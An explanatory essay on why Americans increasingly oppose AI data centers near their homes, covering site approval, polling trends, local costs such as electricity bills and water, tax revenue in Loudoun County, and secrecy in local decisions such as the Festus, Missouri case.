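# Why people oppose AI data centers near them, and what their opposition says about AI

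## How a data center gets approved, and how opposition grew

A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software. Banks, hospitals and streaming services have relied on them for decades, mostly with little attention from the neighbors. Companies build AI data centers mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models, and in 2026 these became some of the most disputed building projects in the United States. By June, more than 800 groups in 49 states were working against about 1,500 planned data centers, according to Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, published by the environmental news site Grist.

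AI needs computing both to train models and to run them. To train a model, a company processes huge quantities of text and images and adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers, which keeps many thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months. The chips work best packed together on one site because they constantly exchange results. Once people start using the model, each answer also takes computing, so demand grows with the number of users and the length of the tasks they give it. Teirstein and Yoder cite a projection that four technology companies will spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

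Engineers usually describe the size of a data center by the electricity it draws. The average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or a steady 1.2 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt data center at full load uses as much electricity as roughly 80,000 households, about what a city of 200,000 people uses at home. Some of the sites now under construction will draw ten times as much. Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, which the operator has to remove with fans, chillers or evaporating water. Diesel generators outside provide backup power if the grid fails.

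### From site search to construction

A developer starts looking for a site before any public body has a decision to make. The developer may be a technology company or a real estate firm that hopes to lease the building to one. It needs a large, fairly flat piece of land, but electricity is scarcer, so it looks near transmission lines and substations. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report, described developers looking in new places for faster power connections, and fights breaking out in farming towns and growing suburbs.

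Next the developer secures the land, usually with options. An option is a contract in which the developer pays a landowner for the right to buy the land at a set price within a set time. If the project fails, the developer can walk away at little cost. The landowner alone decides whether to sign, and often agrees to keep the deal confidential.

Next, or at the same time, the developer asks the local electric utility for a connection. Utility engineers study whether the grid can carry the load, and the two companies negotiate a contract that sets when the power will arrive and who pays for new lines and substations. A state commission regulates the utility's rates and in many states reviews large contracts. Its proceedings are generally public, but few people who live near a future site follow them. A secured power supply makes a site much more valuable, even before anything is built. Maxx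 Kossof, of the Chicago developer the Missner Group, told Levy that developers who fear losing a zoning fight are considering selling their properties as soon as they have power, since "you could have power to a site and it's futile" without zoning approval.

Many states exempt servers and other data center equipment from sales tax by statute, before any particular project is proposed. Property tax breaks more often come from negotiations between the developer and a county, a city or its economic development agency. Officials in these talks sometimes sign non-disclosure agreements, and Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker has asked his legislature for a law on their use, as Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, reported in mid-2026. Sometimes a governor announces the project, as Missouri's Mike Kehoe did with a $15 billion Google data center in New Florence, a town of fewer than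 1,000 people. Residents there were already suing the county over an Amazon project across from the site.

The land-use decision generally comes late in the process, and it is the step where residents get a hearing and their elected representatives vote. Most American local governments divide their territory into zones and list the uses they allow in each. If the site is zoned for agriculture, for example, the developer must ask for it to be rezoned to a category that permits the building. If the zone allows data centers only case by case, the developer applies instead for a conditional use permit, which the local board can grant with limits on noise, height or distance from the property line. Planning staff review the application. A planning commission of appointed residents usually holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and then the elected body (a city council, a county board,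 a township's supervisors) votes. The law normally requires a published notice and letters to nearby landowners, often only a couple of weeks before the hearing. Many residents first hear of the project at this stage, when the developer may already have spent a year or more on it.

But some towns have no zoning, as Levy notes, and others already allow data centers in their industrial zones, where staff can approve the plans without a vote.

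In Hermantown, Minnesota, a suburb of Duluth, a developer proposed a data center campus several times larger than the Mall of America, for a company it has not named. State, county, city and utility officials knew about the proposal for a year before residents did. Internal emails that the city released in response to an environmental group's public records request confirmed this. Documents showing the project's full extent emerged only days before a rezoning vote in October 2025. One neighbor, who runs a six-acre vegetable farm, learned of the project from a newspaper. By January 2026, when Levy reported on the case, the project was on hold while opponents challenged the city's environmental review.

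Some projects never reach the vote. In Matthews, North Carolina, developers withdrew theirs after Mayor John Higdon told them it faced unanimous defeat, even though he said it would have funded half the city's budget. Higdon said messages from residents ran "999 to one against." If a board does vote, the developer may sue over a refusal, and opponents may sue over an approval by arguing that the local government broke its own rules. An approved project still needs building permits and state environmental permits before construction.

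A government can also stop approvals for all projects at once with a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on new applications or permits. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, came close to this in July 2026 when she paused state environmental permits for new data centers for up to a year, and Heatmap's research service counts more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned construction, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

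### How fast opinion moved

Heatmap's polls are the clearest record of how national opinion changed. Four times in twelve months, Heatmap asked registered voters, in the same words, whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live. In August 2025, 43% were in favor and 42% were opposed. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, 71% in May, and 75% in August. In the May poll, 55% of voters were strongly opposed.

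Press reports of this series measure the swing in two ways. NationofChange reports that the share of voters who oppose a data center rose 33 points over the year, from 42% to 75% by August. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reports a 49-point drop by May in net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed, which implies that support had fallen to about 23% by then. The May figure is larger, even though opposition was higher in August, because net support also counts the fall in support.

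Politico's own poll series asks about a data center within three miles of the respondent's home. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reported that in January 2026, 37% of adults supported one, 28% opposed one, and 36% did neither. About a quarter of the same respondents either did not know what a data center was or got its main function wrong. In October, opposition stood at 50%, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). In both series, opposition started low and rose steeply, though the levels differed.

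A third set of surveys, from the polling firm Change Research, started earlier and asked about three locations. The table gives the percentages of registered voters in support and opposed, in that order, from the firm's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026).

| Where the data center would go | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 65 / 14 | 45 / 42 | 36 / 53 |
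| The voter's local area | 51 / 26 | 36 / 52 | 25–26 / 65 |
| Property near the voter's home | 37 / 40 | 23 / 64 | 17–18 / 73–74 |

Undecided people making up their minds can explain only part of the growth in opposition. On the national question, the undecided share fell by about 10 points between March 2025 and April 2026, while support fell by 29. Each survey drew a new sample, so the surveys can't track individual voters, but many people who once supported data centers must have stopped.

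The term NIMBY, for "not in my backyard," comes up in nearly every account of these disputes. It means accepting a kind of facility in general while opposing it near one's home, and people often use it as an insult. It described many voters in March 2025, when 65% supported building data centers in the United States but only 37% supported one nearby. It describes fewer now, because by April 2026 a majority opposed building data centers anywhere in the country, though opposition still rises as the site gets closer.

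Other pollsters who repeated their questions also found that views had become more negative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* shows a smaller rise among likely voters, from 52% in July 2026 to 57% in mid-November. The Pew Research Center asked about the effects of data centers instead of local construction. Its *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share of adults who call data centers mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% in January to 49% in August. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll, told Pluribus News that the backlash was the fastest development in his 15 years of polling Wisconsin.

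### Why the polls disagree about the level

Heatmap found 75% opposed to a nearby data center in August 2026. In October, CNBC found 63%, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), and Politico found 50%. These figures differ because the pollsters asked different questions, not because opposition fell by a third in two months. Several features of a question can change the result substantially.

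The effect of distance is the easiest to measure, because Change Research varied it within one survey. In April 2026, opposition among the same voters rose from 53% for data centers in the country as a whole to 73 or 74% for data centers on property near their homes. Politico specifies three miles, CNBC ten miles, and Gallup "your area," which a respondent in a large county may picture as somewhere well out of sight.

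Offering a middle option probably affects the results as much. In Politico's January poll, 28% of respondents were opposed and 36% took neither side. A month earlier, when Change Research asked about property near home, 64% were opposed and only about 13% were undecided. Neutral answers can't explain the whole gap in opposition, since support differed too, but many people with a mild dislike will choose a neutral answer if offered one. In a survey by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, 38% supported a data center near home, 34% opposed it, and more than a quarter took neither side, Axios reported. Among the 2026 polls, only Politico's January survey had lower opposition. Yet 49% of the same respondents supported a moratorium on new construction, so the low figure is little evidence that the public was content.

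Poll answers also vary with what else the question mentions. Change Research told some voters that data centers power technologies such as AI and left AI out for others. National opposition was 55% with AI and 51% without, and the local answers barely differed. Plautz and Marshall reported a larger gap in Politico's January poll. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris, 49% backed building more data centers in the United States, but 28% did when the question described a push by Trump to develop AI models by building them. The second question added both Trump and AI, so the poll cannot separate their effects, though Barry Rabe, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thought the Trump label weighed especially heavily with Democrats and undecided voters.

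Finally, the pollsters sample different people: all adults for Gallup and Politico, registered voters for Heatmap, and likely voters for Rasmussen. Each poll is therefore best compared only with its own earlier rounds. One exception is Gallup's data center question, which Gallup modeled on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% on that question.

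The wording of the question also affects the results by party. In Gallup's March survey, 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed a local data center. A few weeks later, Change Research found a smaller majority of Republicans opposed, 53 to 55%. When CNBC asked about a data center within ten miles, even supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were more often against it (40%) than for it (29%). Politico's series is again the outlier. In July, 53% of Harris voters but only 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles, according to Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Most polls show more Republicans against a nearby data center than for one, and all of them show more opposition among Democrats. Democrats are also more likely to be strongly opposed, at 56% compared with 39% of Republicans in Gallup's survey.

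These numbers don't show why people object, and there are three competing explanations. The first is that residents are responding to local harms, such as higher electric bills, water use, noise and lost farmland, and expect little in return. The second is that they are angry about how officials and developers make decisions, with the main terms fixed before the public hears of the project. The third is that the data center stands in for AI itself, and people who dislike where AI is going oppose the one part of it that comes up for a vote in their town. All three can be partly true, even of one person. A farmer may fear for her well, resent a year of secrecy, and dislike what the computers are used for.

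## The view that opponents are responding to local costs

A person can oppose a data center without having any opinion about AI. Its customers may live anywhere in the world, but the building, its power lines and its generators are all in one place, and the people there get few permanent jobs from it. On this view, residents who speak against a rezoning are weighing the project's local burdens against its local benefits, as residents have long done with quarries, landfills and warehouses. How reasonable their opposition is depends on the size of those burdens, which varies greatly by type and by county.

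### Electricity bills

The clearest recent effect of data centers on electricity bills is in the region served by PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest. PJM holds auctions to make sure enough power plants will be available in a future year. It forecasts peak demand, plant owners bid to be on call, and the highest bid PJM needs to accept sets the price for every plant. A higher forecast therefore raises what PJM pays all of them, including old plants, so households can pay for data centers that companies have only proposed.

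Supply costs in the region served by the grid operator PJM rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year, according to Dany Bahar and Greg Wright in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the increase to data centers, according to Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, an article on the law and policy site Lawfare. Tran divides that sum among the region's households and gets $300 to $400 a year each, which is too high because shops, offices and factories pay part of it. The campaign group Consumers for a Better Grid estimates that the whole increase of June 2025 added $16 to $20 a month to a customer's bill. If data centers caused about three quarters of that, as the monitor's figure implies, they cost a household $12 to $15 a month.

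The charges have stayed high. Data centers account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of PJM's last four capacity auctions, according to Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), in the trade publication Utility Dive. They account for a much smaller share, 9%, of the region's total wholesale bill, which also covers the electricity itself and had risen 46%, to $56.7 billion, according to Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026).

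Some analysts blame PJM more than the data centers. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how many power plants it needs, and estimated that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations can be true, because data centers raised the demand forecast and PJM's rules determined how much everyone else paid for it. In November, the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

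The longer record points the other way. Many of a utility's costs, such as wires and substations, are fixed, and a large new customer helps pay them. Suppose a utility has $100 million in costs and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, at an average cost of 10 cents each. A data center then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours. The average falls to 9.2 cents if serving the data center adds $15 million in costs, but rises to 11.2 cents if it adds $40 million. The average falls only if the new supply costs less per kilowatt-hour than the old.

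Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tested which case has been more common. Simply comparing states could mislead, because data center companies may pick states where they expect power to stay cheap. The economists therefore used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways to isolate the effect of data centers. Fiber-optic cable tends to follow those highways and data centers follow the cable, but the plan should have no other effect on today's electric rates after accounting for each state's population and economy. They found that every 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. Their simpler comparisons, without the highway plan, gave effects close to zero. Two of the three economists work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund.

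Their data end in 2024, before PJM's increase reached customers in June 2025. They also warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect by making new supply more expensive than old. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found that electricity prices did rise in counties with data centers, but only some years after the facilities arrived. So residents who expect higher bills are probably wrong about most of the past decade and, in PJM's territory at least, right about the past two years.

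A bill is a weak reason to oppose one particular building, though. A household in PJM's region pays for data centers several states away, and if its own town refuses one, the developer may build elsewhere on the same grid. Fear of higher bills can explain why people oppose data centers in general better than why they oppose the one nearby most. (Who should pay for the grid upgrades is a separate dispute, which a later section covers.)

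### Water

Evaporating water is a cheap way to remove heat. Each gallon that evaporates carries off about 2.5 kilowatt-hours, so a 100-megawatt data center that got rid of all its heat this way would use nearly a million gallons a day at full load, roughly as much as 3,000 households. Operators can use less water by circulating liquid in a closed loop, but this usually takes more electricity.

Data centers use modest amounts of water nationally. *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill 2026), a draft paper for the American Institute for Economic Research, cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate that all American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023. About 155,000 households use that much in a year. Power plants, often far from the data centers, consumed another 211 billion gallons to generate their electricity.

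Supplying enough water for three thousand households adds little to demand in a large metropolitan system, but it can double demand on the public supply in a rural county. Tran reports that two thirds of the data centers built or proposed since 2022 are in places already short of water, including parts of Arizona, California, Illinois and Virginia. Alvarez and colleagues found lasting increases in the water that public systems withdrew in host counties. In *Powerless*, an honors thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, de Villa Bourke (2026) reports that the local utility in Loudoun County, Virginia, raised its rates because of strain on its recycled-water system.

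The best-known complaint comes from Newton County, Georgia, where people living near a $750 million Meta data center reported that their wells ran dry or turned bad. Tran writes that they noticed this soon after construction began. The data center was not yet running, so cooling could not have caused these early problems. Excavation might have, but the evidence for that is residents' reports and the timing.

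### Noise, air and land

Data center fans and chillers run day and night, and neighbors describe the sound as a hum. Low-pitched sound passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound, and the decibel scale that most noise ordinances use gives it little weight, so a facility can meet the legal limit and still keep people awake. Good measurements are scarce. The economist Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, cites preliminary research on Northern Virginia that found higher noise levels near data centers. Noise is nonetheless the burden that best fits the local-cost view, because only people nearby hear it.

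Air pollution from on-site engines depends on what they are used for. Diesel backup generators normally run only for short tests and during outages, but gas turbines may run all the time if a developer installs them as the main power supply because it can't get a grid connection soon enough. Both emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. De Villa Bourke judged emissions from on-site generation in Loudoun to be significant, but he had to estimate them because operators don't publish what they use. There is even less evidence about what neighbors breathe.

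The most visible local effect is on land. A campus replaces fields or woods with windowless buildings, substations and transmission lines, and it is hard to undo. Some neighbors fear their homes will lose value. Bahar and Wright found that home prices rose by 2% to 5% after a labor market's first large data center opened, and Alvarez and colleagues also found sustained increases. These are averages over counties or larger areas, so homes closest to a data center could still have lost value. Higher prices also help owners more than renters.

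### Jobs and construction work

A data center takes thousands of workers to build but very few to run. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, came with about 1,500 construction jobs and 357 permanent ones, Hill writes, and Amazon reported about 105 permanent jobs in New Albany, Ohio. De Villa Bourke cites the Virginia legislature's audit commission, which estimated that a typical data center has one employee for every 5,000 square feet. Some warehouses have one employee for every 650 square feet.

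The wider effect on local employment is harder to measure, because developers choose places that are already growing. To account for this, Bahar and Wright compared places that got a data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. Over ten years, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. Both industries are small in most counties, so a typical county gained about 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change.

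Other economists find larger gains in jobs and wages. In Fortune (2026), Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech reported that employment in host counties was about 0.9% higher than in similar counties without a data center in the first three years, and 3.5% higher in the longer term. Wages eventually rose by 5%. Metropolitan counties got most of the gains, while many rural hosts saw little, Benzinga reported. Alvarez and colleagues also found higher employment and wages. Bahar and Wright object that comparisons with ordinary counties would inflate the result, because data center counties were growing faster before the buildings arrived. Their own check is stricter, but it rests on only 52 canceled projects.

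Industry forecasts tend to be larger, and they come from models that multiply a project's spending by assumed ratios. For a proposed data center in Prince George's County, Maryland, Sage Policy Group (2025), an economic consulting firm, projected 4,807 jobs during construction and 309 a year afterward. Even these figures amount to only about one permanent job for every sixteen during construction. A farming town that expects a new factory's payroll will be disappointed on any of the estimates, and its residents can reasonably discount the promise of jobs.

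### Tax revenue and the case of Loudoun County

Tax revenue is the strongest argument for hosting a data center. Servers are expensive, companies replace them every few years, and many places tax them as business property. Sage projected about $20 million a year in county taxes from the Prince George's project. Prince William County, Virginia, took in $293.7 million from data centers in tax year 2024, 77% more than the year before, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025).

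No place has gained more from data centers than neighboring Loudoun County, which has more than 250 of them and has hosted them for almost 30 years. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that the county expects $1.3 billion from them this year. They provide 45% of local taxes and 69% of the growth in tax revenue in the county's 2027 budget, according to *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) by Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group. The buildings occupy less than 3% of the county's land, according to *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (2025), a slide presentation by Buddy Rizer, the county's director of economic development. Data centers add no children to the county's schools, and they bring in $26 in taxes for every dollar the county spends on services for them, according to Rizer's slides.

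Loudoun residents benefit directly through lower property taxes. The county's rate fell from $1.285 per $100 of value in 2012 to $0.805 in 2026, which Rizer values at $3,531 a year for the owner of an average home, worth $735,800. That estimate attributes the whole fall to data centers, which is generous because home values also rose over those years, and a county can lower its rate as values rise without collecting less from anyone. But even half of that saving is more than most projects offer a neighbor.

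The county has also come to depend on the money. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) explains that computers lose value quickly, so the tax on an aging data center shrinks, and the county has had to keep approving new ones to keep its revenue up. Loudoun has set up a fund to cushion the fall in revenue. The Loudoun Coalition wants the county to use the surplus to reduce its debt and to stop increasing its reliance on the industry. Since March 2025 the county has required its elected board to approve every new data center, where many could once go ahead without a vote. At a county open house Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher on a fixed income, told Marketplace that she would accept a tax increase of as much as $1,500 a year if it put an end to the data centers. That is only one resident's valuation of the burden, and it is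 less than half of what Rizer thinks the data centers save her.

Loudoun is also a poor guide to what a rural county will get from one campus. Its revenue comes from hundreds of buildings in a rich suburb, and many other places have offered tax abatements that reduce what they collect.

Virginia's sales tax exemption for data center equipment also cost the state about $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, Bahar and Wright report. Legislators had originally expected it to cost about $1.54 million a year, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. Sowers cites opponents who argue that the exemption costs much more than the property taxes bring in. NVTC, a technology industry group in Northern Virginia, counters that data centers pay more than $1.5 billion a year in state taxes and about $1.3 billion in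 property taxes in the region, even after incentives.

These sums are hard to net against each other because taxpayers all over Virginia pay for the exemption, while a few northern counties collect the property tax. The exemption also loses the state money only if the companies would have come without it. Hill cites a review by the economist Timothy Bartik, who found that such incentives typically change about 12% of the decisions they pay for. At that rate, about $1.4 billion of Virginia's $1.6 billion went to companies that would have come anyway. Bahar and Wright likewise conclude that power, land and fiber matter more than tax breaks in determining where the largest technology companies build. SWVA Today reported during this year's fight over repeal that Rizer disagrees and credits the exemption with much of the $200 billion the industry has invested in the state. Legislators kept the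 exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers, which could raise up to $600 million a year, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*.

### A survey that compared data centers with other industry

If opponents are weighing costs and benefits, they should treat a data center much as they treat any other large facility. Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, tested this in a Harvard/MIT survey of 1,000 Americans that YouGov conducted in November 2025. He scored respondents' views of four kinds of project "in your area" from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.61 for e-commerce warehouses, 0.57 for car factories and 0.37 for petrochemical plants (Salata Institute, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*,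 2026).

Ansolabehere also asked respondents what they expected a data center to do. Sixty-six percent expected higher electricity prices and 58% expected more pollution, but nearly two thirds expected long-term jobs, and about as many expected economic growth. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support a data center than people who expected higher ones. That gap overstates the effect of prices, because people who expect higher bills often expect more pollution and fewer jobs too. When Ansolabehere compared people whose other expectations were alike, the effect of prices fell by about half. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* reports that expected quality of life in the community mattered about twice as much as electricity prices. The Salata Institute, Harvard's climate institute, says it mattered nearly three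 times as much as any other factor.

Ansolabehere concluded that Americans judge data centers much as they judge any large industrial project in their area, as "a mix of benefits and burdens". This is good evidence for the local-cost view as of late 2025, but the main result relies on "quality of life", a term so broad that it may include noise, traffic, a lost view, distrust of the company or plain dislike of what the building is for. People who already dislike data centers will probably also answer that one would make life worse, so the survey can't show whether that answer is a reason for their opposition or a result of it.

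The survey was also taken when 40% of respondents supported a local data center and 32% opposed one, before most of the 2026 fall in support. By March, Gallup found far more opposition to an AI data center than to a nuclear plant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people rank data centers among ordinary industrial projects. Costs could still explain the change if people had learned more about them. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* reports on a January 2026 survey of 8,512 adults. Among those who had heard a lot about data centers, 67% called the effect on home energy costs mostly bad, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. But people who already object to data centers may also follow the news more closely.

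### Whether exaggerated fears still count

Critics of the opposition reply that many of the feared costs are small or imaginary, and their main example is water. Tran cites a commentator on AI who argues that the story has become exaggerated, because AI's resource use is comparable to that of other large industries. The commentator is right about national totals, since data centers use much less water than farming does and AI is not draining the country's rivers.

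Residents at zoning hearings usually ask about their own wells or their town's water supply, and the effect on those can't be judged from the national total. It depends on the cooling system, the aquifer and the utility's spare capacity. A data center with closed-loop cooling in a wet region may have almost no effect, but fears about one with evaporative cooling in a dry county may be well founded. Critics are wrong to dismiss a local case by citing the average, and opponents are wrong to treat the Georgia wells as proof of what will happen in Ohio. Residents often can't settle the matter themselves because companies keep their expected water and power use confidential. Since the building will stand for decades, it is defensible for residents to assume the worst until someone produces the numbers.

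Opponents who are wrong about local costs are still responding to them as they see them. A man who votes against a data center because he wrongly expects his well to run dry is worried about his water. Similarly, nobody would look for a hidden objection to airlines in someone who refuses to fly because she overestimates the risk of a crash. But because the man is mistaken, the remedy is good information rather than a new cooling system.

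A person may already dislike data centers for a reason other than water and then accept whatever claim about water supports the dislike. If water was the reason, opposition should soften when someone corrects the claim. If the person instead raises a new objection after each correction, water was probably never the reason.

Correcting people's beliefs would not necessarily help developers, either. Nearly two thirds of Ansolabehere's respondents expected long-term jobs from a data center, but the best estimates put the gain at one or two hundred jobs across a whole county. People who knew the facts might worry less about water and bills but also expect fewer jobs.

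### What the view predicts

If local costs drive the opposition, people who are more exposed to those costs should be more opposed. The Change Research polls fit this, since opposition was about 20 points higher for a data center near the voter's home than for one anywhere in the country. A sharper test is possible because the costs reach different distances. Noise affects the nearest houses, water use affects a town or an aquifer, and capacity charges affect a whole grid region. Opposition should therefore be strongest within earshot, stronger in dry counties than in wet ones, and stronger in PJM's territory than where rates have stayed flat. It should also be about the same for a data center that stores bank records as for one that trains AI models, if both make the same noise and use the same amount of power and water.

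This view has trouble explaining how quickly opinion changed in 2026. Opposition in Heatmap's polls nearly doubled within a year, and few of those voters can have had a data center built near them in that time. Defenders of the view can answer that bills had risen and that people hear about other towns' troubles before anything is built near them. That is plausible, but it means that most respondents were judging costs they had only heard about, so the polls are weaker evidence about the effects of living near a data center than they appear to be.

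The view also predicts that opposition will fall when local costs fall. If a developer pays for its own power, uses little water, encloses the fans and moves the building away from houses, most people who objected on those grounds would accept it, or at least stop fighting it. Money for schools or lower taxes would also reduce opposition if these benefits outweighed the remaining burden.

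## The view that opponents object to how decisions are made

Some residents would object even to a quiet data center that used little water and paid its taxes, if the county and the company had settled the matter between themselves a year earlier. On this view, their complaint is about who knew of the decision, who got to speak, and whether anything residents said could still change it.

According to this view, the developer has usually settled so much by the public hearing that residents can do little but ask for the project to be approved or rejected. A neighbor who would have accepted the building a thousand feet farther back has little chance of getting that change, so she speaks against the project and is recorded as an opponent. People also care about consent for its own sake. An owner who would gladly have sold a strip of land for a road may fight a government that takes it, even at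 the same price.

### What people count as a fair procedure

Psychologists call this concern procedural justice, or fairness in how decisions are made, and distinguish it from distributive justice, which is fairness in who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker reported the founding experiments in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They put students into staged disputes and varied the verdict and the form of the trial independently. Both winners and losers tended to rate the trial as fairer when their own side, rather than an investigator working for the judge, controlled how their case was presented.

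Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted this control because it helped them get a just result. Tom Tyler, in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), found that it also mattered apart from its effect on the result. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, many of whom had dealt with the police or the courts, and about half of them again a year later. Their acceptance of the authorities depended more on how fairly officials had treated them than on whether they had won. In an experiment the same year, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, some only afterward, and some not at all. Students who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

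Catherine Gross applied these ideas to siting in a 2007 study of a proposed wind farm near Taralga, a village in New South Wales, Australia. She concluded from interviews that people who saw the process as fair were more willing to accept the outcome as legitimate. She also found that some residents cared about the process, others about whether the outcome was fair to everyone, and others about whether it suited them. The study was small and covered one place, and it relied on residents' own explanations of their feelings. Much of the evidence from data center disputes has the same weakness.

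Lists of what makes a procedure fair vary, but most include early notice, a chance to speak (which psychologists call voice), honest information, officials who haven't already taken a side, and a real possibility that what people say will change the decision. A lawful rezoning hearing guarantees some form of notice and voice, but it can lack the other three.

### How officials and developers settle terms in private

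The most common form of secrecy is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which officials promise not to reveal what a company tells them. The AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development* reports that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with a data center built, approved or proposed had an NDA, a count from research by Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and Viktor Newby. Bonds told Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) that the agreements seem to be "standard practice." Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reports that NDAs around Fredericksburg often cover the development's size and its energy and water demands, and sometimes the company's name.

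An NDA can also limit what a city's staff can tell the council members who will vote on a project. In Farmington, Minnesota, several city officials had signed one with the developer Tract. When residents began calling the mayor and council members with questions, staff sent the elected officials Tract's talking points and warned them that staff could discuss only so much, according to the Star Tribune's *Emails show Farmington leaders tried to ‘offset the opposition’*. The council members therefore had the company's case for the project but not everything their own staff knew about it.

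Buyers can also conceal their identity, because developers routinely hold land and file applications through a limited liability company set up for the purpose, whose name need not reveal the owner. In nearby Rosemount, Meta used code names and NDAs to win over local officials months and even years before its identity became public in September 2023, according to documents obtained by the nonprofit Public Record Media. In Montour County, Pennsylvania, the power company Talen Energy sought to rezone hundreds of acres of farmland, and residents asked whether the project was for Amazon. Heatmap reported that officials wouldn't or couldn't answer, in part because a county commissioner had signed an NDA. An activist then published emails that he said pointed to Amazon, and his video went viral.

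Information can stay hidden even after a public body has voted. The Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply a data center near Roanoke, then blacked out the amount of water when a local news outlet asked for the contracts. The outlet sued, WVTF (2026) reported. Orange County, Virginia, at first refused a resident's request to see the NDAs, according to The Franklin News-Post. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reports that contracts in which developers promise benefits to a community were hard to find because many are negotiated in private.

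Short notice, however, is often just what the law provides for. In 2023, Virginia required two newspaper advertisements for a rezoning vote, and the first could run no more than 14 days before the vote.

### Festus, Missouri

Festus is a city of about 13,000 people south of St. Louis. In August 2025 CRG, the real estate arm of the construction company Clayco, dropped a proposed data center in St. Charles, across the metropolitan area, after a public outcry. By August 18 the Festus city administrator, Greg Camp, had sent council members a "confidential" email about a meeting with CRG that covered the site, annexation, zoning and utilities. Leader Publications, the local newspaper company, citing a television station's review of city emails, reported that he then arranged at least five private meetings between the developer and council members. "We have to limit how many Councilmembers can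 attend at the same time," one email read. A meeting of the full council would have fallen under Missouri's open-meetings law. CRG also gave the city its views on the draft rules for data centers.

KBIA's *Data center opposition group sues Festus and proposed developer* (2026) reports that in October an official asked in a text message whether the annexation could proceed without a public hearing, and said that people driving past at highway speed might mistake the notice for a construction sign. Between October 27 and November 24 the council unanimously adopted the rules, annexed about 240 acres and rezoned the site for industry. Officials said at the time that there was no specific plan. In December, after residents filed records requests, the city released emails showing that the talks went back to August. Camp said the talks had concerned only "hypotheticals." CRG had submitted no plan,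 but by then the council had done much of what a plan would need.

Opponents in Festus brought the council 1,400 signatures for a public vote on a ten-year ban, and the city replied that its code had no provision for one. In February, Mayor Sam Richards promised that residents could review the development agreement before the council voted (City of Festus, 2026), and on March 30 he allowed up to two hours of comment in the high school gym. But residents said they had only just received the updated terms. One speaker told the council, "You're not starting a process, you're finishing one," according to The Jefferson Review's *Voices Raised, Votes Cast*. A motion to hold the bill until the next meeting failed, and the agreement passed 6–2.

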